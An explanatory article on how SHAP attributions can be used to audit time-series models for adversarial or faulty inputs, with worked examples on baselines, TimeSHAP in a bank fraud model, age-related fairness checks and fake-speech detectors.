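# Using SHAP to audit time-series models for adversarial or faulty inputs

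## Shapley values, time-series models and the ways inputs go wrong

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. It divides a single output among the model's inputs, giving each a positive or negative share called its attribution. The division follows a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named SHAP and showed that several existing explanation methods were versions of the same idea.

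Many models take sequences as input, such as card payments, heart rates or the water level in a tank. Their operators worry that a model may rely on features it should not, or that it may receive bad data because of an attack or a broken instrument. Attributions seem useful for detecting both problems because they indicate which variables and which moments moved a prediction. How well they work depends heavily on how the method calculates them.

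### What a time-series model computes

A time-series model takes measurements or events in time order and returns one or more numbers, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent, a temperature forecast, or a score for how unusual the last minute of data looks. The input is usually a grid with one row per variable and one column per time step. The model works on a window of this grid, such as the last 100 readings from 20 sensors.

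A recurrent network reads the window one step at a time and carries forward a running summary, the hidden state. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, a survey, give the simplest form of the update:

$$h_t = \sigma(U h_{t-1} + V x_t + c)$$

Here $x_t$ holds the readings at step $t$, and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ summarizes all earlier readings. Training sets the weights $U$ and $V$ and the offset $c$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The prediction typically comes from the last hidden state. Each state feeds the next, so a bad reading at step 1 changes $h_1$, which changes $h_2$, and so on to the end, even if every later reading is correct.

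How much of the error survives depends on the weights. In a simple network whose state is one number, with $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, an error of 1 in a single reading still shifts the state by about 0.35 after ten steps and by about 0.005 after fifty. The two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates that control what the network keeps. Researchers designed the LSTM to learn from distant events, but the property that makes this possible also lets old errors persist. An LSTM's forget gate multiplies the old contents of its memory at every step. If training leaves that gate near 0.99, more than a third of an error remains in the memory after a hundred steps.

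Other designs spread errors differently. A convolutional network slides a filter of fixed length along the sequence, so an error affects only the outputs whose span covers it. A transformer compares all the steps in its window directly, so an error's age does little to limit its effect. Some operators run recurrent networks continuously instead of resetting their state for each window. The damaging reading may then have left the window, and attributions over the window will miss it unless the method also treats the inherited state as an input.

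### How the data go wrong

An adversarial input is one that somebody alters on purpose, while the model is in use, to change the model's output. A thief who knows that a fraud model flags bursts of payments might space out the purchases on a stolen card. A faulty input is wrong by accident, such as when a level gauge freezes and keeps reading 50 cm while the tank fills.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data. For instance, the attacker might relabel a batch of fraudulent payments as legitimate, so that the trained model lets similar payments through. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In a distribution shift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, even though nobody has tampered with anything and every instrument works. When a factory starts making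 a new product, for example, its normal pressures may be unlike any in the training data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. It uses the term "evasion" for attacks through altered inputs. It excludes failures without an adversary, so it doesn't cover a stuck gauge.

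*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight sensor faults. Four distort values (drift, weakened signal, noise and spikes), two distort timing by stretching or compressing part of the record, and two remove information (stuck sensors and missing data). At full strength, a spike reaches 7.5 standard deviations and a gap covers half the window. The paper corrupts only the history that the forecaster reads and keeps the true future as the target, so any rise in error comes from the fault. It excludes changes in the underlying process, including distribution shift.

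The tests used data from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road-traffic sensors. Some models with low error on clean data became much less accurate under faults, and ranking the models by clean error could give a different order from ranking them by their worst error under a fault. An operator who has checked accuracy only on clean data therefore knows little about how a model will perform when a sensor fails.

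These categories differ in cause, but the cause can't always be identified from the numbers that reach the model. A frozen gauge and an intruder feeding in a constant value can produce the same sequence, and anything calculated from that sequence and the model alone, including attributions, will then also be the same. Results from Windmann and colleagues suggest that the categories overlap only partly. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to perturbations chosen to worsen its predictions, was among the best defences where distorted values caused most of the damage. On the traffic data, where stuck and missing readings mattered most, training on related simulated faults worked better.

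Poisoning is a different problem because the model itself is damaged, even if the input at the time of use is genuine.

### Auditing, alarms and location

Auditing a model means checking whether it relies on things it should not. An auditor collects attributions over many inputs and compares them with domain knowledge. If a model that predicts pump failures draws most of its score from the hour of the day, that is an important finding about the model, even though every input was clean.

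A detector decides whether to raise an alarm about one input or one short stretch of data. It is judged by the share of bad inputs it catches and its rate of false alarms. An ordinary anomaly detector, trained on normal data, uses the raw readings. An attribution-based detector uses the attributions instead, on the theory that an attack or fault disturbs them in a recognisable way. It has to outperform the ordinary detector to justify the extra computation.

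After an alarm sounds, the next task is to locate the cause. An engineer with 20 sensors wants to know which to inspect first, so methods are judged by how often they rank the sensor responsible near the top. At this stage, the output to explain is often the alarm score rather than the original prediction.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Attributions might shift consistently enough under attack to trigger an alarm, while the largest attribution goes to a healthy sensor. Ranking the sensors also doesn't test whether the alarm is real, because a false alarm has attributions too, and some sensor will always rank first.

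### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Write $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ is present. Employee $i$ adds $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ to that group, and the amount can vary with who is already there. The Shapley value is the average addition over all the orders in which the employees could arrive:

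$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all players, and $|N|$ is the number of players. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

To apply this to a model, treat the inputs as the players and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values. A model usually cannot run with holes in its input, so the absent inputs need stand-in values. These come from the baseline, which is either one reference value per input or a sample of background data over which the method averages the output. With a single baseline point $x^b$, the attributions for an input $x$ satisfy

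$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing) = f(x) - f(x^b).$$

In any one order, adding the inputs one at a time moves the output from its baseline value $f(x^b)$ to its actual value, so the changes sum to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders preserves this sum, so the Shapley values also add up to that difference. With a background sample, the average output over the sample replaces $f(x^b)$.

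Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy both it and two other properties: an absent input gets zero attribution, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. This result holds only for a fixed $v$, which depends on how the analyst chooses to remove inputs. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms that differ in how they remove inputs, how they estimate the average, or both. Two analysts who use different baselines can disagree about which sensor mattered, even when both sets of attributions satisfy all three properties.

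### A model with two sensors

Suppose a model takes readings $a$ and $b$ from two sensors and computes $f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 2ab$. At the baseline, $a = b = 0$, the output is 10. At $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the output is 26, so Shapley values divide the difference of 16 between the two sensors.

If $a$ arrives first, it raises the output from 10 to 14, an addition of 4. If $a$ arrives after $b$, it raises the output from 16 to 26, an addition of 10. The average addition for $a$ is 7. Sensor $b$ adds 6 when it arrives first and 12 when it arrives second, for an average of 9. Each average includes half of the 6 that the interaction term $2ab$ contributes here.

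Now let sensor $b$ fail while $a$ goes on reading 1, correctly.

| State of sensor b | Reading of b | Output | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 3 | 26 | 7 | 9 |
| Stuck at the baseline | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Spiking | 9 | 50 | 13 | 27 |

The stuck sensor has lowered the prediction by 12 points, but its attribution is zero. By definition, a reading that equals its baseline value gets no attribution, because swapping one for the other changes nothing. This can easily happen in practice. Engineers commonly rescale inputs so that zero stands for the training average, which makes zero the convenient baseline. If their software also fills gaps in the data with the average, a dead sensor gets no attribution.

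Changing the baseline moves the blind spot but doesn't remove it. If the baseline is $a = 0$, $b = 3$, where 3 is the normal reading of $b$, the sensor stuck at 0 receives an attribution of −9. But a sensor stuck at 3 now receives an attribution of zero, however far the true value later moves from 3.

The healthy sensor's attribution also changes. Sensor $a$ reads 1 throughout, but its attribution falls from 7 to 4 in one failure and rises to 13 in the other because of the interaction term $2ab$. Without that term, it would be 4 in all three rows. This may be harmless for raising an alarm, since a change in any attribution is a signal, but it can send an engineer trying to locate the fault to the wrong sensor.

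A poor choice of baseline can make SHAP attribute an anomaly entirely to the wrong input. Suppose two gauges measure the same tank, and an anomaly detector's score is the gap between them, $|x_1 - x_2|$. Both should read 5, but gauge 2 fails and reads 0, so the score is 5. With a baseline of zero for both gauges, gauge 1 receives an attribution of 5 and gauge 2 receives none. Changing only the baseline, to 5 for both, moves the whole attribution to gauge 2, the faulty one.

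### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

Two sensors allow four combinations of present and absent, few enough to check by hand. With 20 sensors over 100 time steps, treating every reading as a separate player gives 20 × 100 = 2,000 players and $2^{2000}$ combinations, a number with over 600 digits. Checking every combination is infeasible even for much smaller windows. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats each reading as a player in a climate dataset with 14 variables and 24 time steps, which gives $2^{336}$ combinations. It samples random orders instead, restoring the readings one by one, which takes 337 model evaluations per order.

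An analyst can also choose coarser players, such as whole sensors (20 players) or whole time steps (100 players). TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for recurrent networks, can work at either level. Coarser players give less detail, so a sensor-level attribution does not show when the sensor mattered. Adding up the attributions of a sensor's individual readings does not give the sensor-level attribution either, because all 100 readings enter or leave together in the sensor-level game, which changes the combinations being compared.

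KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model, using only its inputs and outputs. It draws random combinations of present and absent inputs, fills in the absent ones from background data and records the model's output each time. Then it fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each input. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights for the combinations that make the regression coefficients equal to the Shapley values when every combination is included. When only a sample is used, the coefficients are estimates and can differ between runs.

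Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) report in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* that KernelSHAP becomes impossible to compute on long windows because the weights are too small for the computer to represent. With 2,000 players, the formula divides by numbers around $10^{600}$, but standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent numbers above about $10^{308}$.

DeepSHAP is specific to neural networks and much faster. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input, or baseline, and passes the differences back through the layers. DeepSHAP repeats this for many baselines and averages the results. It treats the nonlinear parts of the network as if they were linear between the actual input and each baseline. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an open-source attribution library, describes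 the results as approximate SHAP values for a linearised version of the network. Chen and colleagues class the method as biased, so more computing time does not make its results converge to the true Shapley values.

GradientSHAP also needs a differentiable network. It picks a random baseline from the background data and a random point on the line between that baseline and the actual input, usually with a little noise added. At that point it computes the gradient, or how fast the output changes with each input. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages over many draws. The result estimates expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) presents as a way to avoid depending on one arbitrary baseline. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the sum of the attributions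 converges to the current output minus the average output.

The individual shares can still differ from Shapley values, because the gradient calculation moves all the inputs away from the baseline together instead of changing them one at a time. For the two-sensor model above, with its single zero baseline, the two calculations happen to agree on 7 and 9. If $a^2b$ replaces the interaction $ab$, Shapley values split that term equally, but the gradient calculation gives two-thirds of it to $a$. An auditor therefore cannot confirm the individual shares by checking only that their sum is correct.

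### Sequences that could never occur

The exact Shapley calculation and KernelSHAP both run the model on records that mix real readings with replaced ones, which is a bigger problem for sequences than for most other data. For example, if the level in a large tank is 50 cm and rising by a millimetre a second, and the training average is 35 cm, replacing the reading at step 41 with the average produces a record in which the tank loses 15 cm of water in one second and regains it in the next. A random combination is worse, since it may jump between real and baseline values dozens of times in one window. The training data contained no such records, so the model's output on them is more or less arbitrary, and the Shapley formula averages those outputs in with the rest.

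The same problem remains if the replacement comes from another day's data instead of the average. Every value is then a real reading, but the gauge did not produce them in that combination. Villani and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP assumes independent inputs, which is rarely true of time series because neighbouring readings resemble one another. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) observes that a point made of every variable's mean need not look like real data either. For example, if a plant's pump is always either on or off, its mean can describe a partly-on state that never occurs.

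DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP avoid the spliced records. DeepSHAP runs the network only on the actual record and on whole baseline records. GradientSHAP runs it on blends of the two, in which every reading has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its actual value, apart from any added noise. Blending doesn't introduce the sudden jumps that splicing does, but it can still produce an impossible record, such as one with a pump half on when the pump is running in one record and stopped in the other.

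Analysts still use replacements from a baseline or from background data largely because they are convenient. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that they make it possible to explain a black-box model without significant modifications. Changing one variable alone is also a fair test of whether the model's calculation uses that variable, even if the resulting input is unrealistic, and Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of attribution for debugging for roughly that reason. Impossible sequences are therefore less of a problem for an auditor than for an engineer who wants to locate a fault.

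When KernelSHAP replaces one reading in a smooth signal, the result looks just like a spike fault, and forecasters can be sensitive to those. The attribution may then partly measure the model's reaction to the replacement. The problem is worse with anomaly detectors, which are built to react to abnormal records. Researchers have proposed replacing neighbouring steps as a group, or drawing replacements that fit the remaining readings, but both methods have drawbacks.

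### Attributions and causes

Chen and colleagues describe removing an input in SHAP as a kind of intervention on the numbers that enter the model, not on the things those numbers represent. Replacing a temperature reading with its average, for example, does not change the motor's temperature. If SHAP assigns temperature a large attribution in a model that predicts motor failures, that attribution would be the same whether the heat causes the failures or a worn bearing causes both.

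Villani and colleagues show that in a linear model that forecasts a series from its own past values, each past value's attribution is its weight in the model multiplied by its difference from the baseline, the value that SHAP substitutes for it. The attribution doesn't depend on what caused the reading, so a tank level far above the baseline gets the same attribution whether the tank is about to overflow, the gauge has drifted, or somebody has changed the number on its way to the control room.

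## Bank fraud: finding what a recurrent model relies on

In an account takeover, a criminal breaks into someone's bank account and moves the money out. The final transfer may look ordinary, so fraud models also use the activity leading up to it. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explained the predictions of one such model, trained on data from a real bank. Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, developed the method, and many later attempts to apply SHAP to sequences build on it.

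The model was a GRU that took one client's history of logins, enrolments (such as registering for online access) and transactions, and produced a fraud score for the latest event. The researchers wanted to know which events, and which features of those events, had raised the score.

### Rows, columns and cells

The history forms a matrix $X$ with one row per feature and one column per event. To remove part of it, TimeSHAP needs a baseline, usually an event in which every feature has its average value. Repeating that event across all the columns gives a matrix $B$ of the same size as $X$. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which players are present, and let $D_z$ be the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model then runs on one of two mixtures:

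$$\text{features: } D_z X + (I - D_z)B \qquad\qquad \text{events: } X D_z + B(I - D_z)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying from the left keeps or replaces whole rows, and multiplying from the right does the same to columns. The rest of the method is KernelSHAP, with rows or columns as the players.

Suppose a client aged 78 has three events and the average age is 45. TimeSHAP removes age by writing 45 in all three columns. It removes the second event by replacing the second column with average values, so the age row reads 78, 45, 78. A real client could have the first history but not the second.

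Features that depend on neighbouring events cause a similar problem. *Leveraging Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Crime Detection* (2026), for example, gives each transaction a field for the minutes since the previous one. If an analyst replaces one event in such a history, the next event's field still contains the minutes since the replaced event.

The feature level is therefore better for checking whether the model uses age. The auditor has to look at clients across the whole age range, because clients of exactly the baseline age get no age attribution.

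Attributions for single cells, such as the amount of one transaction, are harder because there are so many cells. TimeSHAP first finds the events and features with the largest attributions, then treats each cell where they intersect as a separate player and groups the others. Three events and four features give twelve cells to examine, which is manageable, but a single corrupted cell can escape notice if neither its event nor its feature was selected.

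### Merging old events

A client may have hundreds of events on record, most of them irrelevant to today's transfer. TimeSHAP merges the older events into a single player, a step called pruning. The name is slightly misleading, because these events stay in the calculation and lose only their separate attributions.

To decide where to cut, the algorithm treats the old events and the recent events as the two players in a game. It starts with only the latest event in the recent group and moves the boundary back one event at a time until the absolute attribution to the old group falls below a tolerance the analyst chose.

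Suppose a history has 50 events, the model scores it 0.82, and a history made entirely of average events scores 0.02. The two attributions must then add up to 0.80. With a tolerance of 0.025, the search might go like this:

| Recent events | Score with only old events real | Score with only recent events real | Attribution to old events | Attribution to recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
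| 2 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

In the first row, the old events raise the model's output by 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20 when added first and by 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46 when added second, so their attribution is the average, 0.33. By the fourth row, the attribution of the old events is 0.01, so the search stops. The 46 oldest events become one player and the four latest remain separate, which reduces the number of combinations from about a quadrillion for 50 players to 32 for five.

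With 32 combinations, the computer can try them all, so the result no longer depends on which ones it happened to sample. Pruning therefore reduces the variance of the attributions as well as the amount of computation. Recurrent models allow a further reduction in computing time. The merged block is always either entirely real or entirely average, so the program can store the network's hidden state after each version and rerun the network on only the recent events. The documentation for Feedzai's *TimeSHAP* package strongly recommends giving the program access to the hidden state because this makes it much faster.

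The tolerance limits only the combined attribution of the old events. If one old login raises the score by 0.20 and another lowers it by 0.20, the block's attribution can be near zero, and the search will then merge both. So when an auditor is looking for tampering in a client's distant history, a small attribution to the merged block doesn't show that nothing in it mattered.

### What the fraud model had learned

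In sequences the model flagged as fraud, pruning could cut the history to about 10% of its original length because older events received very little attribution.

The model relied mostly on recent events. The latest event, the one under review, accounted for 41% of the score on average, and earlier events accounted for the rest. An investigator who looked only at the suspicious transfer would miss most of what influenced the score, and a false record a few events earlier could change the outcome.

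One pattern that stood out was an enrolment followed by a login and then a transaction. Fraud analysts recognised it as a sign of account takeover, since it matches a criminal setting up access, logging in and taking the money.

Their recognition is reassuring, but it's fairly weak evidence that the attributions are right, because an explanation can match expert opinion and still misdescribe the model. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) has the same problem. It applies SHAP to a different kind of fraud model, which takes a network of clients and payments as input, and checks two fraud cases against known signs of account takeover. The attributions pointed to transactions in quick succession and to a large payment right after a small one. Both make sense, but the researchers already expected such patterns, and nobody knew independently what the model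 was using.

Researchers can get around this by adding a known shortcut to the training data. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) added a telltale value at a single point of each training series, so that a model could learn the label from that point alone. At least 24 of 40 datasets were clearly affected, which shows how readily time-series classifiers pick up unintended features. The paper's detection method uses gradients, not SHAP, but the same set-up would test any attribution method, because the experimenter knows which point should rank first.

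### How the age finding became an audit result

The attributions to the client's age were notably high, which Bento and colleagues took as a sign of possible discrimination. The high attributions meant only that the model's score changed a lot when an average age replaced the real one. This could have an innocent explanation, since criminals may target older people more often, in which case age would help the model protect them.

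SHAP can't settle this, because it uses only the model, the input and the baseline, not the true outcome. A client whom the model rightly flagged can have the same attributions as one whom it wrongly flagged, so SHAP doesn't show how often the model is wrong or whom its mistakes harm.

A later check measured how the model's suspected behavior affected clients by comparing false-positive rates, the share of legitimate cases that the model wrongly flags. It found higher rates for older clients. The check needed records of which cases were really fraud, but not SHAP.

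Bento and colleagues say the higher rates confirm the suspicion of discriminatory reasoning. The two results don't quite establish this, because false-positive rates can differ between groups even when a model never sees age. Suppose a bank has 100,000 younger clients and 100,000 older clients, and 1% of the younger and 2% of the older suffer a takeover. In both groups, the model catches 80% of takeovers, and half of its alarms are correct.

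| | Younger clients | Older clients |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Takeovers caught | 800 | 1,600 |
| False alarms | 800 | 1,600 |
| Legitimate clients | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.81% | 1.63% |

The rate for older clients is twice as high, but alarms are equally reliable in both groups. A model that uses only logins and payments could produce these figures.

The attribution showed that the model used age, and the error rates showed that it was wrong more often for older clients. To test whether using age caused the additional errors, an auditor could change only the age in the wrongly flagged histories and count how many alarms disappear, or retrain the model without age and compare the error rates again.

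The general procedure is to calculate attributions over many inputs, find a feature whose influence looks wrong, and then run a test that doesn't depend on SHAP and could show that the suspicion is mistaken. The attributions shorten the search. A bank could compare error rates across every feature it records, but with many features some gaps would appear by chance, and the attributions give it a reason to check age first.

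The right test depends on what the auditor suspects. Comparing acceptance rates, for example, can miss unequal treatment, because a model may accept the same share of two groups for different reasons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that if a model's explanations are distributed independently of group membership, its predictions are too, but that the converse is false. It proposes training a second model to predict group membership from the original model's attributions. If the second model succeeds, the original treats the groups differently, even if their acceptance rates are equal.

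Reporting both Shapley values and error rates is better still. *Achieving Fairness in Predictive Process Analytics via Adversarial Learning (Extended Version)* (2024) gives the Shapley values of protected variables before and after correcting the model, alongside true-positive and false-positive rates for each group. Readers can then see whether the errors changed when a variable's influence fell.

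Comparisons of attributions between groups may be unreliable when one group is small. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that explanations can be less faithful for minority groups because the data around them are sparse. If a bank has few clients over 80, their attributions may be among the least reliable. The model's error rates for these clients will also be uncertain, but ordinary statistics can quantify that uncertainty.

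### Who decides that a feature is implausible

Someone has to decide which features the model should not rely on, preferably before seeing the audit's results. The mathematics doesn't distinguish a suspect feature, such as age, from an acceptable one, such as transaction amount. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) makes this decision an explicit step. Its method needs background knowledge that sorts the features into those that define a group, those that act as proxies for it, and those that are independent of it.

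The sorting can be difficult. For example, the number of years a client has held an account is related to age but might also be a sensible input for a fraud model.

Some proxies are defensible, as an example from hydrology shows. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined models that predict river flow. In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature went with an increase in predicted flow even when no rain fell, which a hydrologist would call spurious. In snowy catchments, the models often used potential evapotranspiration, a measure of how much water the air could take up, as a stand-in for whatever drives snowmelt. This proxy is easier to defend because warmth and sunshine increase both potential evapotranspiration and snowmelt, but it could still fail if the relationship between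 them changed.

Age in a fraud model might be a stand-in of this kind, carrying information about whom criminals target, which the bank doesn't record directly. Fraud analysts can judge whether that is plausible, but they aren't the right people to decide whether using age is acceptable. Even if an analyst finds age an excellent cue, a lawyer may regard it as a protected characteristic. Jain et al. (2024), in *Promoting Fairness and Exploring Algorithmic Discrimination*, treat age as a protected characteristic in home-loan decisions and examine the trade-off between fairness and the model's performance.

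A false fraud alarm may delay an older client's payment, but a missed account takeover may cost that client their savings. Removing age from the model's inputs could reduce the delays but increase the losses.

A bank or a regulator also has to decide which definition of fairness matters most. The invented bank above satisfies predictive parity, because an alarm is equally likely to be correct in either group, but it fails equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites results showing that a model generally can't satisfy both and also flag equal shares of each group.

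Auditors still face the decision if they delete the suspect feature. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports an audit of models trained on Taiwanese credit data without the gender column. Using SHAP, the auditors identified marital status, age and credit limit as strong proxies for gender. Each could look like a reasonable input to a credit model, so an auditor who judged them one at a time might pass all three.

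### TimeSHAP in later work

Hospital researchers have been among the main users of TimeSHAP. Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, adapted it to patient records with irregular gaps and to a GRU that makes a prediction at every time step, not only at the end. In business-process research, *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) describes how TimeSHAP merges old events, but instead looks for meaningful segments within a sequence. This is one of several later ways of grouping time steps.

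The closest recent parallel to the bank audit is *TILTomorrow today* (Bhattacharyay, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025), which describes GRU and LSTM models trained on records from 844 patients with brain injuries in 51 intensive care units. The models used up to 2,008 variables to predict how intensively doctors would treat pressure inside the skull the next day. TimeSHAP, with older days merged, ranked earlier treatments among the most important predictors of a change in treatment intensity.

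This suggests that the models may have relied more on doctors' habits than on the patient's condition. The researchers could check this because they had also trained models without treatments or doctors' impressions. After the first day, the full set of variables explained up to 51% of the variation in next-day changes, and the reduced set up to 35%. The information about care therefore mattered, but most of the predictive power remained without it. Retraining also showed that the extra variables significantly improved predictions of reductions in treatment but not of increases, a difference that the ranking didn't show.

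The study was meant to explain medical practice, not to find faults in a model, but an auditor would follow up one of its findings. When the daily report of complications was missing, the prediction could shift noticeably towards less treatment. Perhaps staff skip the form when a patient is doing well. If so, a change in paperwork or a software fault that loses the form could shift the prediction the same way, even if the patient is no healthier.

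Tests of whether TimeSHAP's attributions are faithful to the model have given mixed results. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025) reports faithfulness scores for TimeSHAP that range from 0.378 on brain recordings to 0.937 on maintenance data. The paper's own method scored almost the same as TimeSHAP on each of these datasets, so the dataset affected the scores far more than the method did.

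TimeSHAP did much worse when Yeo, Kang and colleagues tested it on five hospital models built wholly or partly on transformers, in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). They replaced the readings that each method ranked highest with the same patient's nearest other reading of that variable, then measured how far the prediction moved. TimeSHAP scored 0.009 to 0.029, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for a random ranking and 0.031 to 0.067 for Integrated Gradients, a relative of GradientSHAP.

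This was a hard test for TimeSHAP because it required ranking individual cells across 48 hours and more than 130 variables, while TimeSHAP gives separate attributions to only a shortlist of cells. The replacement values also differed from the averages that TimeSHAP normally uses, and the developers of a competing method ran the comparison. Even so, TimeSHAP's ranking barely beat chance, which makes it a poor basis for suspecting any particular reading.

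Newer fraud models also use architectures other than the GRU. *FraudTransformer* (Aminian, Wong and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at the bank HSBC, uses a GPT-style model with a separate component for the time between events. TimeSHAP will run on such a model because it needs only a function that turns sequences into scores. Before relying on the attributions, a bank would need to repeat the faithfulness test on its own model, ideally at the level of whole features, since the age finding came from feature-level attributions.

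## Fake speech: checking what a detector listens to

Some services identify callers by voice, which gives fraudsters a reason to imitate voices with software. A fake-speech detector scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic. As with the bank's model, an auditor wants to know what the score depends on. Speech makes a good test case because researchers can cut a suspect part out of every recording and measure the detector's error again.

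### Attributions over a recording

Much of the research uses the logical access section of ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and fake recordings. The fakes fall into 19 groups called attacks, numbered A01 to A19. These use only 17 algorithms, because two from the training data appear again in the test data under new numbers. Most are text-to-speech systems, which read written words aloud in a synthetic voice. Others use voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. Developers train detectors on the first six attacks and test them on the other 13. They usually measure the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings at the same rate as it accepts fakes. This is called the equal error rate, and it is 50% for random guessing.

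Some detectors take the raw waveform as input, which has 16,000 readings per second, and SHAP can treat each reading as a player. Others take a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency that records the strength of each frequency in short overlapping windows of the recording. Each cell in the grid is a player. Four seconds of speech give 64,000 players in the waveform and, at a typical resolution, about 250,000 in the spectrogram. Researchers have therefore used DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, which don't need to test combinations of players.

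Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection*, applied DeepSHAP to two spectrogram detectors. The attributions to individual spectrogram cells were too scattered to read, so the researchers averaged them over frequency to get a curve over time, and vice versa. On one recording, PC-DARTS relied mostly on the gaps between speech, while 2D-Res-TSSDNet relied more on the speech itself. On another, 2D-Res-TSSDNet treated sound near 0.5 kHz as evidence of a genuine voice and sound near 0.6 kHz as evidence of a fake. The researchers picked these recordings to illustrate what SHAP could reveal, so the examples don't show how often either detector behaves this way.

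A follow-up paper, *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection* (Ge, Todisco and Evans, 2022), examined the six training attacks one by one. The researchers applied GradientSHAP to 2D-Res-TSSDNet and a related model that takes waveforms as input, using 100 random recordings per attack. They kept only the highest 0.2% of attributions, which is 8 milliseconds of sound in a four-second waveform, and listened to the recordings to work out what those moments had in common.

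| Attack | Type | Waveform detector | Spectrogram detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | Text-to-speech | Vowels | Low frequencies, often the first half second |
| A02 | Text-to-speech | Vowels, often a single one | Low frequencies, above 6 kHz, "s" sounds |
| A03 | Text-to-speech | Vowels, more thinly spread | Low frequencies |
| A04 | Text-to-speech from joined snippets | Opening non-speech, starts and ends of speech | All frequencies, unvoiced sounds, clicks |
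| A05 | Voice conversion | Starts of speech, vowels | All frequencies, strongest in the lower ones and near 2 and 4 kHz |
| A06 | Voice conversion | Audibly distorted speech | Below 3 kHz |

The two detectors often relied on different parts of the same fake. With A06, for example, the waveform detector's attributions fell on audible distortions, but the spectrogram detector's did not consistently do so. The researchers trained a separate pair of detectors for each attack, so the table shows which cues a detector uses when it has seen no other fakes. A general-purpose detector may use different cues.

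The importance of the first half second for A01 may reflect an accident of the dataset. The researchers suspected that it mattered because A01's recordings start with less silence than genuine ones.

### A baseline that hides silence

This second study used zero, which represents silence in a waveform, as the baseline for every reading. GradientSHAP's attributions tend to shrink as a reading approaches its baseline, so the method was poorly suited to testing whether the waveform detector relied on silence.

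The problem is worst with synthesizers that output exact zeros during pauses, where a genuine recording has faint room noise. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes these zeros as a well-known shortcut for detectors. A detector could identify every fake from them, yet SHAP with this baseline would give them no attribution, as with the sensor stuck at its baseline value.

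In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran both SHAP methods on one newer detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST. DeepSHAP, with 20 genuine recordings as its baseline, gave more importance to non-speech, while GradientSHAP, with the zero baseline, highlighted speech. The disagreement persisted across the whole test set. The different baselines probably explain part of it, but the two methods also calculate attributions differently.

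Tests of faithfulness didn't settle which method to trust. When noise replaced the moments each method ranked highest, the detector's error rose more for GradientSHAP than for the three other methods tested. But on recordings that were only partly fake, GradientSHAP gave more weight to the genuine parts, while DeepSHAP gave more to the fake ones.

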